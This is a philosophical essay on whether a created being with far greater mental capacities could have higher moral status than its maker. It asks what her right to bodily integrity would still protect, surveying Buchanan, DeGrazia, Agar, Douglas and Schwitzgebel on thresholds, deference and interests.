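# Whether a Created Being Could Have Higher Moral Status than Its Makers, and What the Right to Bodily Integrity Would Still Protect

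## Moral status and the right to bodily integrity

A being's moral status is how much it counts morally compared with other beings, and which protections others owe it. Most people rank ordinary adult humans above sheep and mice, and most philosophers who defend that ranking point to what human minds can do. By the same reasoning, if someone made a being with a mental life far beyond that of humans, it could rank above them. Under the right to bodily integrity, nobody may touch, enter or use a person's body, or take any part of it, without that person's consent. People usually invoke this right among equals, for instance when a patient refuses an operation or a man declines to give his brother a kidney. They less often ask whether it would hold against a being of higher status.

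Suppose a woman makes a being whose mental life far surpasses her own, and everyone who knows the being says it matters more than she does. The being falls ill and will die unless surgeons graft bone and nerve from her arm into it. Nobody else's tissue will do. She would lose the arm for good but otherwise recover, and she refuses.

The case raises three separate questions: whether the being really has a higher moral status than its maker, whether she has a duty to give up the arm, and whether anyone may take it by force if she refuses. The answer to one does not settle the others. A mother might owe an arm to a child who is exactly her equal, so a duty to give does not depend on higher status. The being might matter more than its maker and still have no claim to any part of her. Even if she would be wrong to refuse, it might still be wrong for anyone to force her. And someone who thinks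 she owes nothing could still think that surgeons may take the arm if enough depended on it.

### Moral standing, moral status and persons

A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, and not only as a means to others' ends. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2013), adopts this definition from the philosopher Allen Buchanan, along with his point that moral status is comparative, meaning that one being with standing may count for more than another. Some writers treat "moral standing" and "moral status" as synonyms. The distinction is useful here because hardly anyone would deny standing to a thinking, feeling being that somebody had made, whereas its status is disputed.

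*The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs* quotes Frances Kamm's definition of moral status, under which a being that has it can give people reason not to destroy it, or to help it, "in its own right and for its own sake". Someone who beats a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas a vandal who slashes a painting wrongs only its owner and perhaps the public.

*The Grounds of Moral Status* (Jaworska and Tannenbaum, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) distinguishes two ways of understanding the reasons that moral status gives. For utilitarians, a being counts morally if its pleasures, pains and other interests are included in the sum that determines the best action. Non-utilitarians hold that a being with moral status gives people reasons that come before that sum and may conflict with it, and that anyone who ignores those reasons wrongs the being. On the utilitarian view,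 the maker's case seems easy to settle, because an arm matters less than a life and so the being gets the arm whatever its rank. The question of status matters most to people who think some protections hold even when violating them would produce a better total.

A sceptic may ask whether the concept of moral status adds anything to the concepts of interests and obligations. David DeGrazia analyses moral status entirely in those terms. In his account, a being has moral status if moral agents have obligations regarding it, it has interests, and the obligations rest at least partly on those interests. He keeps the term as convenient shorthand. Clarke and Savulescu (2021), in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, mention that it can also connect what others owe a being with the non-moral facts about that being, above all its capacities, though this connection is in doubt when those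 capacities exceed the human range.

Philosophers call the status of ordinary adult humans "full moral status". Its core is a very strong presumption against interfering with a being by killing it, experimenting on it or making it suffer. In Jaworska and Tannenbaum's account, the presumption holds even when the interference would do no harm. Only rare circumstances override it, perhaps a threat to a very large number of lives, and even then there is reason to regret interfering. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid such a being and to treat it fairly, but other considerations override the reason to aid far more easily than they override the presumption against interference.

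The being's moral status gives its maker a reason to help it, while the maker's status gives everyone a reason not to cut her. Between equals, the reason not to cut is much stronger. The being's higher status would therefore justify taking the maker's arm only if it strengthened the being's claim to aid enough to outweigh her protection against being cut.

The term "full moral status" suggests that no status is higher, and Jaworska and Tannenbaum write that none is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* also uses the word "full" but expressly takes no side. Clarke and Savulescu think higher status is possible. A being with such status would be a "supra-person", or "post-person" in Agar's terminology.

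In this vocabulary, a person is a being with the moral status of typical adult humans, whatever its species or material. This definition leaves open which capacities matter. Many philosophers instead define persons by their capacities. Agar describes a Kantian version, on which a person is capable of practical reason and can hold others to account and answer for itself. He also describes a Lockean version, on which a person is rational, self-conscious and aware of having interests that last over time. Clarke and Savulescu doubt that such definitions help determine who has full status. Writers disagree about whether infants, great apes, Neanderthals or future intelligent machines are persons, so appealing to personhood replaces one hard question with another that is about as hard.

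### What might give a being its status

The least demanding proposed basis for moral status is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, which most animals share with humans. Kant held that practical reason, the capacity to set ends for oneself, gives every rational being a dignity that others must respect. Jeff McMahan and Michael Tooley have proposed forms of self-awareness, and Tooley's version is awareness of oneself as a continuing subject of mental states. Infants have neither practical reason nor that kind of self-awareness, so some philosophers count the potential to develop a sophisticated mind, which would include infants but also, in most versions, early fetuses. Others count membership of the human species, or of any species whose typical adults have such minds, though critics reply that descent or the ability to interbreed is an odd basis for moral rank. Still others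 appeal to relationships, such as being someone's child or belonging to a community. Jaworska and Tannenbaum object that a relationship gives reasons only to those inside it, so a visiting Martian would have no such reason to spare a human infant.

A created being may belong to no species, as Clarke and Savulescu observe of artificial intelligence. If moral status required species membership, such a being would have none, however rich its mind. Many philosophers who base status on mental capacities hold that every being that crosses a certain threshold has the same status. A greater mind might mean higher status only if status kept rising with capacity above that threshold.

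People can also easily mistake a strong reason to protect or help a being for evidence of its high moral status. A parent has an especially strong reason not to kill her own child, but the child does not rank above other children. The child's status gives every moral agent a reason not to kill the child, and the parental relationship gives the parent an additional one. Similarly, the maker may have a special obligation to the being because she made it. If she feels that she in particular ought to give the arm, she may be responding to that history, in which case her feeling is poor evidence that the being ranks above her.

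### The right to bodily integrity

In *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, Douglas (2014) describes the right to bodily integrity as a protection against intentional interference with one's body, or against certain kinds of it, whatever the motive or result. In his example, Smith pins Jones down and cuts off his hand while Jones protests. Smith infringes Jones's right whether he is pursuing a family feud or saving Jones from gangrene, and his purpose affects only whether the infringement is justified. Seizing an arm would therefore still be an infringement, whatever the made being's need and any rank it may have. Its need and rank could serve only as grounds for overriding the right.

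Philosophers call an infringement of a right a "violation" only when nothing justifies it. Douglas (2025) writes in *What Does It Take to Trespass on a Person's Body?* that a doctor who secretly injects someone with a safe and effective vaccine infringes the right to bodily integrity, but does not violate it if the injection has enough justification. A person can waive the right by consenting, and perhaps forfeit some of its protection by committing a wrong.

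It is harder to say which acts count as interference. Douglas starts with touching, but that leaves out a host who damages a guest's organs by draining the oxygen from the guest's bedroom without entering it. Counting every change to the body as well would include too much, such as a wave of the hand that stirs the hairs on someone's arm, or a true warning about an escaped lion that raises a neighbour's stress hormones. He provisionally defines interference as touching the body, or significantly altering it by means that do not work through the person's psychology. This leaves some cases open, such as a perfume that produces attraction, but amputation is clearly interference.

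Consent decides whether an act infringes the right, and the gravity of the act affects how hard the infringement is to justify. A surgeon who removes an adult patient's limb with informed consent does not infringe the right, whereas someone who cuts an adult's hair without permission does, as *On the Child's Right to Bodily Integrity* illustrates. Archard (2008) argues that even putting a cotton swab in a person's mouth without her consent is a wrong in itself, distinct from any later misuse of her DNA. These wrongs are slight compared with a stabbing, and Douglas, Forsberg and Pugh (2020), in *Compulsory medical intervention versus external constraint in pandemic control*, accordingly treat the right as graded, with stronger protection against more severe interference. A person could therefore consistently accept compulsory vaccination in an epidemic and reject compulsory amputation.

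Many philosophers derive the right from self-ownership. They argue that people own themselves, including their bodies, so others may not use those bodies without permission. But the right differs from ownership, which normally includes a right to sell. A right to keep others out of one's body does not by itself include a right to sell a kidney. States also tax property to help people in need, so anyone who calls an arm property has to explain why states may not take arms for the same reason. Other philosophers model the right on a state's sovereignty over its territory. Warren Quinn, whom *Extended Implicit Bias* quotes, argued that a person's body and mind are parts of her, and that an arrangement that gave her no say over them "would be a grave indignity", however much it served human welfare. On his view, the maker can object that the arm is part of her, without claiming to own it.

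Bodily integrity is also different from autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own life and choices. *Defending an inclusive right to genital and bodily integrity for children* gives the clearest reason to separate them, which is that one can violate the bodily integrity of someone who is not autonomous, such as a small child. Herring and Wall (2017), in *The Nature and Significance of the Right to Bodily Integrity*, argue that the body is where the self joins the rest of the world, so interfering with it needs more justification than interfering with a choice.

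Douglas and his colleagues doubt that the body is so special. People's sense of who they are also depends on their loved ones and their surroundings, and a long quarantine cuts them off from both. If the right to bodily integrity is strong because the body is close to the self, the rights to freedom of movement and association might be just as strong. This argument somewhat weakens the claim that any bodily intrusion, however small, is worse than any confinement. It weakens the maker's claim much less, since on a graded view removing an arm is among the most severe interferences.

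### Harm, aid and enforceable duties

If the maker refuses, the being dies of its illness. If surgeons hold the maker down and operate, they injure her. Many moral theories treat these cases differently because they recognise a stricter duty not to harm people than to aid them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that without this distinction, there could be no objection to active euthanasia where passive euthanasia is permissible, and the failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition and measles would call for an outcry. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents disagree. A consequentialist will therefore compare the loss of an arm with the loss of a life, add any wider effects, and care little about which loss someone caused and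 which someone allowed. For everyone else, the surgeons have far more to justify than the maker does. But the maker is not a bystander, since she brought into existence the being that now needs her.

A duty is enforceable if other people may force the person who has it to comply. Most people think the state may collect unpaid taxes by force. Fewer think anyone may drag a man to the bedside of a dying friend he promised to visit, even though he does wrong by staying home. The maker's duty to give the being her arm could also be unenforceable. The being might then have a just complaint against her, and she might deserve blame, but the surgeons would still not be permitted to touch her.

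The maker may also have no duty at all, in which case giving her arm would be supererogatory, meaning good but not required. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), David Heyd traces the idea to Roman Catholic thought. Lutherans and Calvinists attacked it fiercely, and secular ethicists took it up late, with an article by J. O. Urmson in 1958. Someone who regards the gift as supererogatory will admire a maker who gives her arm and will not condemn one who keeps it. They may still think the loss of the being is very great, but they deny that the size of the loss settles what the maker must do.

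### Why the two debates grew apart

Arguments about moral status came mostly from disputes over whether, and how much, animals, embryos and people with severe cognitive impairments count morally. Philosophers used the same kind of example when they extended these arguments to beings with higher status than persons. Clarke and Savulescu, for instance, note that people eat sheep and would sacrifice them to save a human from a runaway trolley, then ask whether supra-persons might treat humans the same way. In such examples the stronger party uses the weaker, and no one asks a person to give up a limb voluntarily.

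Arguments about bodily sacrifice took nearly the opposite course. In 1971 Judith Jarvis Thomson published a defence of abortion that granted, for the sake of argument, that a fetus is a person. Her main example was an unconscious violinist who needs another person's kidneys. Clarke and Savulescu mention her in a note as the author of a famous argument for abortion that does not rely on moral status. Because she had conceded the fetus's status, she could ask what one person may demand of another's body, and later writers on the subject had little reason to reopen the question of status. This probably explains much of the separation between the two literatures. Writers on status compared beings of different rank but said little about duties to donate. Those who wrote about donation assumed that the people involved were equals, and varied how much the recipient needed and how much the donor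 would have to give up.

Agar comes close to connecting moral status with the right to bodily integrity. He calls supra-persons "especially morally needy beings", whose needs should take precedence over those of persons, and he concludes that it would be wrong to risk making them. His advice is for people who have not yet made such a being, but the woman in the case has already made one, and it needs her arm.

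## Whether greater mental capacities could give higher moral status

The argument for giving a created being higher moral status than its maker extends the usual explanation of why people have higher status than sheep, which is that people have greater mental capacities. It succeeds only if having even greater capacities can still raise a being's status once it is a person.

Agar illustrates how moral status can rise with mental capacity by imagining a sheep whose cybernetic implants give it the mental powers of a human adult. The sheep could reason about what to do, be held accountable for its choices and hold others accountable for theirs. It would then be wrong for its owner to send it to slaughter. Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that this sheep would have become a person. They disagree about whether enhancing its mind further would raise its moral status above that of a person.

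Not every improvement raises moral status. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) describes genetically modified mice that surpass ordinary mice in memory, learning, problem solving and colour vision, and that live up to 65% longer. Such a mouse may lose more by dying early, but hardly anyone would say it has higher moral status than other mice. The altered sheep is different because it can do something ordinary sheep cannot do at all. A being with a mind far beyond the human might also have a new kind of capacity, or it might only have better versions of the capacities humans already have.

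### Buchanan's case for personhood as the highest status

Allen Buchanan argued against higher moral statuses in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He was writing about people who improve their own capacities by genetic or cybernetic means, but his argument applies equally to a created being.

He relies on what he calls the moral equality assumption, that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. On the Kantian account he favours, the relevant characteristic is the capacity to act for reasons and to answer to others for what one does. A brilliant judge and a man who can barely plan his week both have that capacity, so the judge has no stronger right to life.

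Buchanan explains this equality by treating personhood as a threshold, unlike wealth, which increases with every extra coin. Once someone has the capacity for practical reason, how well they use it makes no difference to their status. If technology greatly increased that capacity, Buchanan expects the result to be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with a higher status.

In a later exchange with David DeGrazia, Buchanan explained why the capacity to respond to reasons matters in this all-or-nothing way. If a being can respond to reasons, others must reason with it and may not treat it as an object to manipulate. They may coerce it only under certain conditions, and they may hold it responsible for what it does. A shepherd owes his dog decent treatment but not an explanation. All these duties apply as soon as a being has the capacity, and Buchanan finds it hard to see what further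 duties of similar importance could follow from having more of it.

Buchanan holds that persons are inviolable, unlike animals, which people may sometimes sacrifice for a greater good. If the protection of persons were already absolute, no being could have greater protection. Jeff McMahan answers that inviolability comes in degrees, which would leave room for a being that is even harder to justify sacrificing than a person.

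Finally, Buchanan asks what the higher threshold would be. A being might calculate faster or remember more than we do, but it is hard to see why either ability should give it a higher moral status. He admits that this objection is not decisive and warns that people should not "confuse a failure of imagination with conceptual incoherence". Still, he finds the claim unconvincing until someone describes the threshold.

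The moral equality assumption applies to any being with the characteristics sufficient for being a person. A supra-person could presumably reason and answer for itself, so the assumption would make it everyone's equal by definition. Yet the support for the assumption comes from how people rightly regard one another, and all of those people are human. That supports equality across the range of human minds, but it is disputed whether it also supports equality across all possible minds.

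### Strong and weak thresholds

Thomas Douglas distinguishes two kinds of threshold for mental capacity. Above a strong threshold, no further gain in capacity raises moral status. Above a weak threshold, moderate gains do not raise it, but very large ones might. If humans are above only a weak threshold, they could all have equal moral status even if a being with far greater capacities could have a higher one.

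Agar explains weak thresholds with the example of a language school. The school uses a placement test to put students in an introductory, intermediate or advanced Spanish class. The intermediate class includes some students who barely made it out of the introductory class and others who just missed the advanced one. The school teaches them together despite their different abilities. A student moves up a class only if she improves a great deal.

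Suppose personhood requires a score of 100 for practical reason, and the most gifted human scores 200. If 100 is a strong threshold, a being that scores 20,000 has the same moral status as a human who scores 100. If it is a weak threshold, everyone from 100 to 200 has the same status, but the being at 20,000 might have a higher one. Because all existing people score between 100 and 200, their equality is consistent with both kinds of threshold, and comparing them cannot show which kind is real. Their equality counts only against the view that every gain in reasoning raises status.

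The school example does not show that personhood is a weak threshold. Agar points out that on a scale with several thresholds, only the highest can be strong. A student in the advanced class can keep learning Spanish all her life without moving up, because the school has no higher class. Persons might be like the intermediate students or like the advanced ones, and the example is consistent with both.

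Thresholds of both kinds also face the problem set out in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, that it seems arbitrary to grant a status to one being and deny it to another that has only slightly less of the relevant property. Someone who believes in supra-persons has to defend a line above persons as well as the line below them. Buchanan pressed this point against DeGrazia, who must either give up thresholds, so that any being with more of the capacity outranks any being with less, or explain where the higher threshold lies. The first option would rank humans against one another, which neither philosopher wants.

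Buchanan admits that the lower line has borderline cases too, but he thinks people can usually tell whether a being is open to reasons at all. It would be much harder to judge that a being was so open to reasons that it belonged in a new category. This somewhat supports his view that the lower line is more natural, but there could still be a higher line that humans would find hard to locate.

### An attempt to describe supra-persons

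DeGrazia tried to describe people with greater mental capacities by imagining a population in 2145 whose ancestors had altered their genes over generations. Its members typically learn ten to twelve languages, remember their early childhood clearly, and notice how their upbringing and biology push them towards particular thoughts and acts. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and they judge as well under stress as at leisure. They so rarely act against their own better judgement that they think anyone who does has a psychological disorder.

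The supra-persons DeGrazia imagines tend to see themselves as different in kind from ordinary people, much as people see themselves as different in kind from animals. They disagree about what follows from this. Some hold that only reliable moral agents are nearly inviolable, and that ordinary persons may be sacrificed for the general good. Others hold that personhood is enough for full protection, and a few think that all sentient beings have equal status. Without saying which view is right, DeGrazia claims only that the supra-persons would have about as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals.

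Buchanan replied that DeGrazia's beings would be more morally admirable than humans without having a higher status. People already distinguish admiration from status. A nurse who never loses her temper and gives half her salary to charity deserves more admiration than her selfish neighbour, but a surgeon still may not take the neighbour's kidney to give to her. Reliability is also a matter of degree, and more reliable humans do not have a higher status than less reliable ones.

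The philosopher James Wilson took Buchanan's side. In *Persons, post-persons and thresholds* (2011), he argued that DeGrazia's comparison presupposes that the moral equality assumption is false, and that DeGrazia had given no reason to think it false. The objection is fair. If moral status depends only on whether a being can answer for its acts, supra-persons would lack the justification for ranking themselves above persons that persons have for ranking themselves above sheep. But the objection shows only that appealing to DeGrazia's beings cannot refute the assumption. We would still need a positive argument that it holds for minds far beyond the human. DeGrazia answered his critics in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), where he noted that Buchanan remained doubtful.

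### Agar's answer to the demand for a description

Agar accepts that he cannot say what the higher criterion would be, and he argues that humans should expect this difficulty, which he calls the inexpressibility problem. It arises on any account that bases status on a cognitive capacity, because he thinks truly understanding such a capacity involves being able to exercise it. Someone who truly understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can write out the key steps of the proof. Likewise, someone who truly understood the reasoning that makes a being a supra-person could do some of that reasoning, however badly, and would therefore already be one.

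A being with lower moral status might notice that beings like itself suffer more often than beings of another kind, who spare themselves by passing the suffering on. It would not understand why this was justified, if it was. Agar thinks that persons could be in the same position, able to see what supra-persons did but not to follow their reasons.

This shows at most that the human failure to describe a higher criterion does not prove that none could exist. Agar himself says that the failure is equally consistent with there being none. Nobody can imagine a proof that the square root of 2 is rational, for example, because no such proof could exist.

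Agar's account of understanding may also be too demanding. A person who cannot sing in tune can explain what perfect pitch is and recognise who has it. Agar allows that people can easily imagine someone reading the twenty-volume *Oxford English Dictionary* in minutes, though they could never do it themselves. They might also be able to describe a supra-person's capacity from outside. *The perils of post-persons*, a largely sympathetic commentary, argues that such beings are easier to conceive of than Agar suggests. If so, Agar would have no excuse for leaving out a description, but he might be able to provide one.

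### Whether to defer to better reasoners

Agar proposes that if humans cannot judge the higher criterion for themselves, they rely on beings who can. He compares this to a moderately good mathematics student trusting a much better one. It still seems absurd to him that 0.999 recurring equals 1, but he believes it because people with better mathematical judgement do.

To support the comparison, Agar draws on the philosopher Michael Smith's view that true moral claims are those people would accept if they were ideally rational and ideally informed. Cognitively enhanced beings would not be ideal, but they would come closer than humans. They would know every morally relevant fact that humans know, and more. Agar concludes that, if they were sincere, their view of who has higher moral status would be more likely to be right.

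David Wasserman, a philosopher who works on ethics and disability, doubts that humans would have good reason to defer to enhanced beings. Agar treats moral truths as if experts could eventually reason their way to them, as they do with mathematical truths. Wasserman calls this extreme even for someone who believes in objective moral truth. Smith appealed more modestly to the gradual consensus on slavery, workers' and women's rights, and democracy. Wasserman also doubts that enhanced beings would conclude in good faith that they ranked above everyone else.

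Agar's own example, that 0.999 recurring equals 1, somewhat supports the first doubt, because a sceptic can check it. If *x* is 0.999 recurring, then 10*x* is 9.999 recurring, and subtracting *x* leaves 9*x* = 9, so *x* is 1. People trust mathematicians on difficult results partly because they can check easier ones like this. Nobody has a comparable way to check a verdict about moral rank. A being that declares itself humanity's superior also has a great deal to gain, while a mathematician gains nothing if 0.999 recurring equals 1. Agar requires the beings to be sincere, which rules out lying, but sincere people can still favour themselves.

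The history that Smith cites may even count against Agar's prediction. As people reasoned better about slavery, women's rights and democracy, they abolished ranks they had once thought natural. If that trend continued, better reasoners might abolish the rank of supra-person before anyone held it. Agar could reply that the old ranks were mistaken because they reflected no relevant difference in capacity, while the gap between persons and supra-persons would be real. That reply is reasonable, but even if it is right, the history does not support his prediction.

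Humans also cannot defer to beings with greater mental capacities, because no such beings exist. Humans can only guess what they would say, and Agar offers an inductive argument for his guess.

### The induction from rocks, sheep and persons

Agar starts by asking whether the relevant capacities have an upper limit. Knowledge of English has one, because nobody could know the language better than a speaker who knew every word and rule known to the community of English speakers. Mathematical knowledge has no such limit, since there are almost certainly truths beyond any that humans could reach. He thinks practical reason resembles mathematics, because nothing sets a maximum for logical reasoning, abstraction or memory. Capacities could therefore exceed those of persons without limit, and a higher moral status might lie somewhere in that range.

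Agar then counts the moral statuses that people already recognise. Rocks have a status of zero. Sentient beings that are not persons, such as sheep and toads, count in their own right but less than persons do, and persons are the third level. Someone who carries a rock out of a burning building and leaves a cat to die makes a moral mistake, as does someone who saves the cat and leaves a person. Since there are three levels within the range of minds that humans know, Agar thinks it unlikely that there are no further levels in the vast range beyond. He calls the argument moderately strong and concludes that cognitively superior beings would probably recognise a fourth level.

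Agar compares his reasoning with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Astronomers know of only one planet with intelligent life, but they infer from the huge number of other planets that life might have arisen elsewhere. He considers his argument stronger because it rests on three observations rather than one.

The comparison makes the induction look stronger than it is. Life on Earth shows that intelligence can evolve, and it could evolve on other planets too. A fourth moral status would be a new kind of thing, and the existence of sheep and persons, however many, does not show that it can occur. Agar's induction also rests on only two steps between the three known levels, from rocks to sheep and from sheep to persons.

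The rock's status of zero is the weakest of Agar's data points. He insists that a rock has a moral status of zero, whereas the concept of roundness has no status at all, since a choice between sacrificing a person and sacrificing roundness would make no sense. But the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, another of Agar's critics, explains simply that rocks count for nothing because they cannot feel or think, so nobody can hurt or kill them, and nothing anyone does to them affects them. He regards talk of moral status as mostly a convenient shorthand for differences in capacity that strike people as morally relevant.

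If Hauskeller is right, counting the recognised levels of moral status is the wrong way to argue for a higher one. An explanation of why each recognised level matters supports its ranking, so anyone proposing a fourth level would have to identify a further difference that matters in the same way. Hauskeller therefore sees too little reason to expect that radically enhanced beings would have a higher status. Agar can answer that the inexpressibility problem prevents humans from identifying the difference, but then the argument for a fourth level rests on induction alone, with no explanation of why that level would matter.

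Nobody knows enough about what produces moral status to say whether there could be a status higher than those we already recognize. Whether a series continues depends on what produces it. Someone who had seen ice, water and steam might guess that more heat would produce a fourth state of matter, and they would be right, since it produces plasma. Someone who had seen an egg become a caterpillar, a chrysalis and then a butterfly would be wrong to expect another stage, even though they had seen more stages than the first person.

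The number of levels a person recognises also depends on their other moral views. Someone who gives all sentient beings equal status recognises only one step, from no status to some, while someone who ranks chimpanzees above sheep and sheep above shrimps recognises several and could extend the series with more confidence. Many philosophers accept Agar's three levels, but these are human judgements about humans' own place in the world.

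The induction gets most of its remaining force from the fact that humans drew up the ranking and put themselves at the top. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the scale of possible statuses ended exactly at our own. That is a good reason to doubt that personhood must be the highest status, but it falls well short of establishing Agar's claim that a fourth level is probable. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), Douglas is more sympathetic to the possibility of supra-persons and disputes only Agar's conclusion that making them would be wrong.

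Even a successful induction would leave open how far the scale extends. Terrill (2021), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, considers both that there could be endlessly many higher statuses and that status could reach a limit somewhere above persons. Buchanan, by contrast, holds that it stops at persons. Terrill then argues that supra-persons would pose a problem even for someone who insists that full moral status is the highest there is. Supra-persons would by definition have the highest status, so only they would have full status, and ordinary persons would have only partial status.

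Part of this fall is only a change in label. The maker in the example no longer ranks highest once the being exists, but she can reason and answer for her acts just as well as before. Terrill goes further and holds that persons would then count as having only rudimentary capacities. That would follow only if protection depended on a being's rank, which someone who bases protection on the capacities themselves has no reason to accept.

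### More of the same, or something new

In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes two ways a being might have higher moral status than humans. It might have far more of something that already matters in humans, which he calls the quantitative path, or it might have a capacity that humans lack entirely, which he calls the qualitative path.

Which greater capacities might raise a being's moral status depends on the moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, a machine capable of vastly more pleasure than any human might deserve much more moral weight. Someone who bases moral status on reason could say the same of a vastly more rational being. Another theory bases the special value of human life on flourishing in friendship, work, play and imagination, and a being might surpass humans in all of these.

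Schwitzgebel sees a problem with each version. People do not think that someone with intense joys and miseries deserves more consideration than someone with a calm temperament, or that more rational, productive or playful people deserve more than others. If equality among humans means that everyone above a certain level counts the same, a superhuman being would count the same too. He suggests two possible replies. The being might have so much more of the relevant capacity that it differed from humans in kind, which is in effect Douglas's weak threshold. Or it might receive more weight in practice because it had more at stake, although its formal status would be equal to that of humans, not higher.

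The qualitative path avoids this problem. A sea turtle can feel pleasure and pain but cannot consider and follow ethical norms, while humans can do both. Schwitzgebel suggests that another being might have both capacities and also a third, which he labels Z. Humans could no more conceive of Z than a sea turtle could understand cryptocurrency. Terrill's illustration is the Heptapods, extraterrestrials in Ted Chiang's short story "Story of Your Life" whose language goes with an entirely different experience of time.

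Philosophers can dismiss Z more easily if they think that moral standing depends on only one thing, such as pleasure or practical reason. Schwitzgebel observes that those who think it depends on several things have no clear reason to believe that humans have every capacity that matters.

The qualitative path also fits the recognised steps better than Agar's argument does. Sheep differ from rocks in being able to feel, and persons differ from sheep in being able to answer for their acts. In both steps the higher being gains a capacity that the lower one wholly lacks, so the obvious next step is another new capacity. Agar relies instead on practical reason, which persons already have, growing without limit. He could reply that enough growth might bring a new capacity, much as the growth of ape-like minds eventually brought language and law.

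Humans could hardly assess a claim to higher moral status based on a qualitatively different capacity. Schwitzgebel says he can present the possibility only abstractly. If a created being had Z, a capacity humans lack, its maker could not recognise Z or judge why it mattered. She would have to take the being's word for it, and Wasserman's doubts about deference would apply again. She could see that a being thought faster and felt more deeply than she did, but this superiority would be only quantitative, and equality among humans casts doubt on the idea that quantitative superiority raises moral status.

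A greater mind also might not raise a being's moral status. If vulnerability is part of what makes others owe a being protection, a powerful being that was very hard to hurt might rank below ordinary persons. The being in the example is vulnerable, since it is dying and needs a graft. But the possibility shows that greater capacities would raise status only on some accounts of what gives a being status.

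### Grounds of equal worth that do not come in degrees

Other philosophers reject the scale of capacities. Patrick Lee argues in *Having a Rational Nature as the Basis for Being a Subject of Rights* (2017) that rights depend on the kind of thing a being is. He contrasts a being's nature with its accidental attributes, which in this tradition are features it can gain or lose while remaining the same being. On this view, a student's skill at algebra is accidental because she could forget it all and still be herself, but she could not remain the same being without her rational nature, which Lee describes as a nature oriented to conceptual thought and deliberate choice.

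A being either has a rational nature or does not, so nobody has more of it than anyone else. An infant has one before it can reason. Lee also defends the view against the objection that some living humans, such as those with radical cognitive impairments, lack a rational nature. A chapter published by the US President's Council on Bioethics similarly argues that all human beings have a special dignity. It adds that people who believe in this dignity almost always hold that it is equal, so no class of humans should rank below another in law or policy. Many religious believers likewise hold that God made every human in his image, which does not come in degrees.

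On such views, a created being with a rational nature would be its maker's equal, however much better it reasoned. Whether something people built could have a nature in Lee's sense is a separate question. The chapter's claim is about human beings, so it does not by itself place non-human beings in the ranking.

These views are a better reply to the quantitative path than to the qualitative one. If a rational nature ranks above a merely sentient nature, a third kind of nature might rank above both. Like rational nature, it would not need to come in degrees. A defender of equal worth would have to show that no nature could rank above a rational one, and showing that humans share rational nature equally does not establish this.

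Ungraded views have a clearer advantage when it comes to humans with very limited mental capacities, whom Jeff McMahan discusses in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009). Philosophers brought these humans into the debate about animals because most people believe they are just as inviolable as anyone else. The philosophers took that belief as fixed and argued that common attitudes to animals are inconsistent with it, since some animals may have comparable capacities.

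The same belief causes trouble for the extrapolation to supra-persons. If a man whose mental capacities are no greater than a dog's has the same status as other humans, then something besides his present capacities must give him that status, perhaps his nature, his membership of humanity or his relationships. His lower capacities have not lowered his status, which weakens the assumption that higher capacities would raise anyone else's. A defender of the extrapolation can reply that either capacities or something else can give a being full status, but that only capacities can raise it further. The defender could instead deny that the man has equal status. That would keep the theory simpler, but most people would find it much harder to accept than the claim that nothing has higher status than a person.

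## Whether stronger interests could count for more without higher status

A created being could have a stronger claim than its maker even if the two had exactly the same moral status. A nurse with one dose of morphine gives it to the patient with a shattered leg rather than the one with a sprained wrist because the first has more at stake, though both have the same status. A being with a mental life far beyond a human's might have more at stake than any person in almost every conflict, so its claims could prevail in most of them without its having higher status.

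### Respect and interests

In his 2012 reply to Buchanan, DeGrazia compares two models of moral status. On the respect model, which is essentially Buchanan's view, animals count morally but only persons are inviolable or nearly so. On the interests model, all sentient beings have the same moral status, and only because they have interests. People may still treat a dog differently from a child, but only because the two differ in interests, capacities and circumstances.

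The interests model has to explain why nearly everyone favours humans over animals in an emergency. In one of DeGrazia's cases, disease-carrying rats threaten two small children in their house, and the parent, finding no safe way to remove the rats, kills them as painlessly as possible. In another, four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat. All five will drown unless one goes overboard, so the people throw out the dog. DeGrazia thinks both choices are right and that neither requires ranking humans above animals, because the rats are a threat, however innocently, and the dog loses less by dying than any of the people would.

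The two models differ over beings far above humans. DeGrazia argues that anyone who accepts the respect model should also accept a level above persons. Buchanan bases the high status of persons on their capacity to answer for what they do, but DeGrazia replies that this capacity comes in degrees. People expect a well-trained dog to come when called and a small child not to hit other children, though neither is a full moral agent. If a dog's slight accountability leaves it below persons, then beings who hardly ever act wrongly could rank humans below themselves for the same reason. The interests model has no level above persons, because it gives all sentient beings the same status.

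DeGrazia tentatively prefers the interests model, partly because it does not place humans below anyone. The model also explains directly why cruelty to animals is wrong, and it gives humans with very limited mental capacities the same status as everyone else. DeGrazia also thinks nobody could credibly suspect humans of designing the model to favour themselves.

Buchanan rejected the comparison with dogs. He denied that even the most intelligent dog is accountable at all, and repeated that supra-persons would be more admirable than humans without having a higher status. If he is right, persons have a capacity that dogs lack altogether, and supra-persons would not differ from persons in that way. In his reply to the commentaries, DeGrazia allowed that Buchanan had made a decent case about dogs, but found it somewhat arbitrary to treat accountability as the only thing that matters. Other philosophers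 have proposed awareness of oneself over time, agency or symbolic thought, and DeGrazia thinks many animals have such capacities in some form and to some degree. Buchanan's position is therefore strong only if accountability is the sole basis for the status of persons, and he would have to show that separately.

Thomas Douglas, who is sympathetic to the interests model, pointed out that it protects humans less than DeGrazia suggested. One being may be owed more than another because its interests matter more, which would be higher status, or because it has more or stronger interests. The interests model rules out only the first reason. The people of 2145 would probably have far more and far stronger interests than ordinary humans. Even if everyone had equal status, then, hospitals might be right to deny ordinary humans basic treatment, such as a life-saving antibiotic, in order to give the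 others sophisticated treatment.

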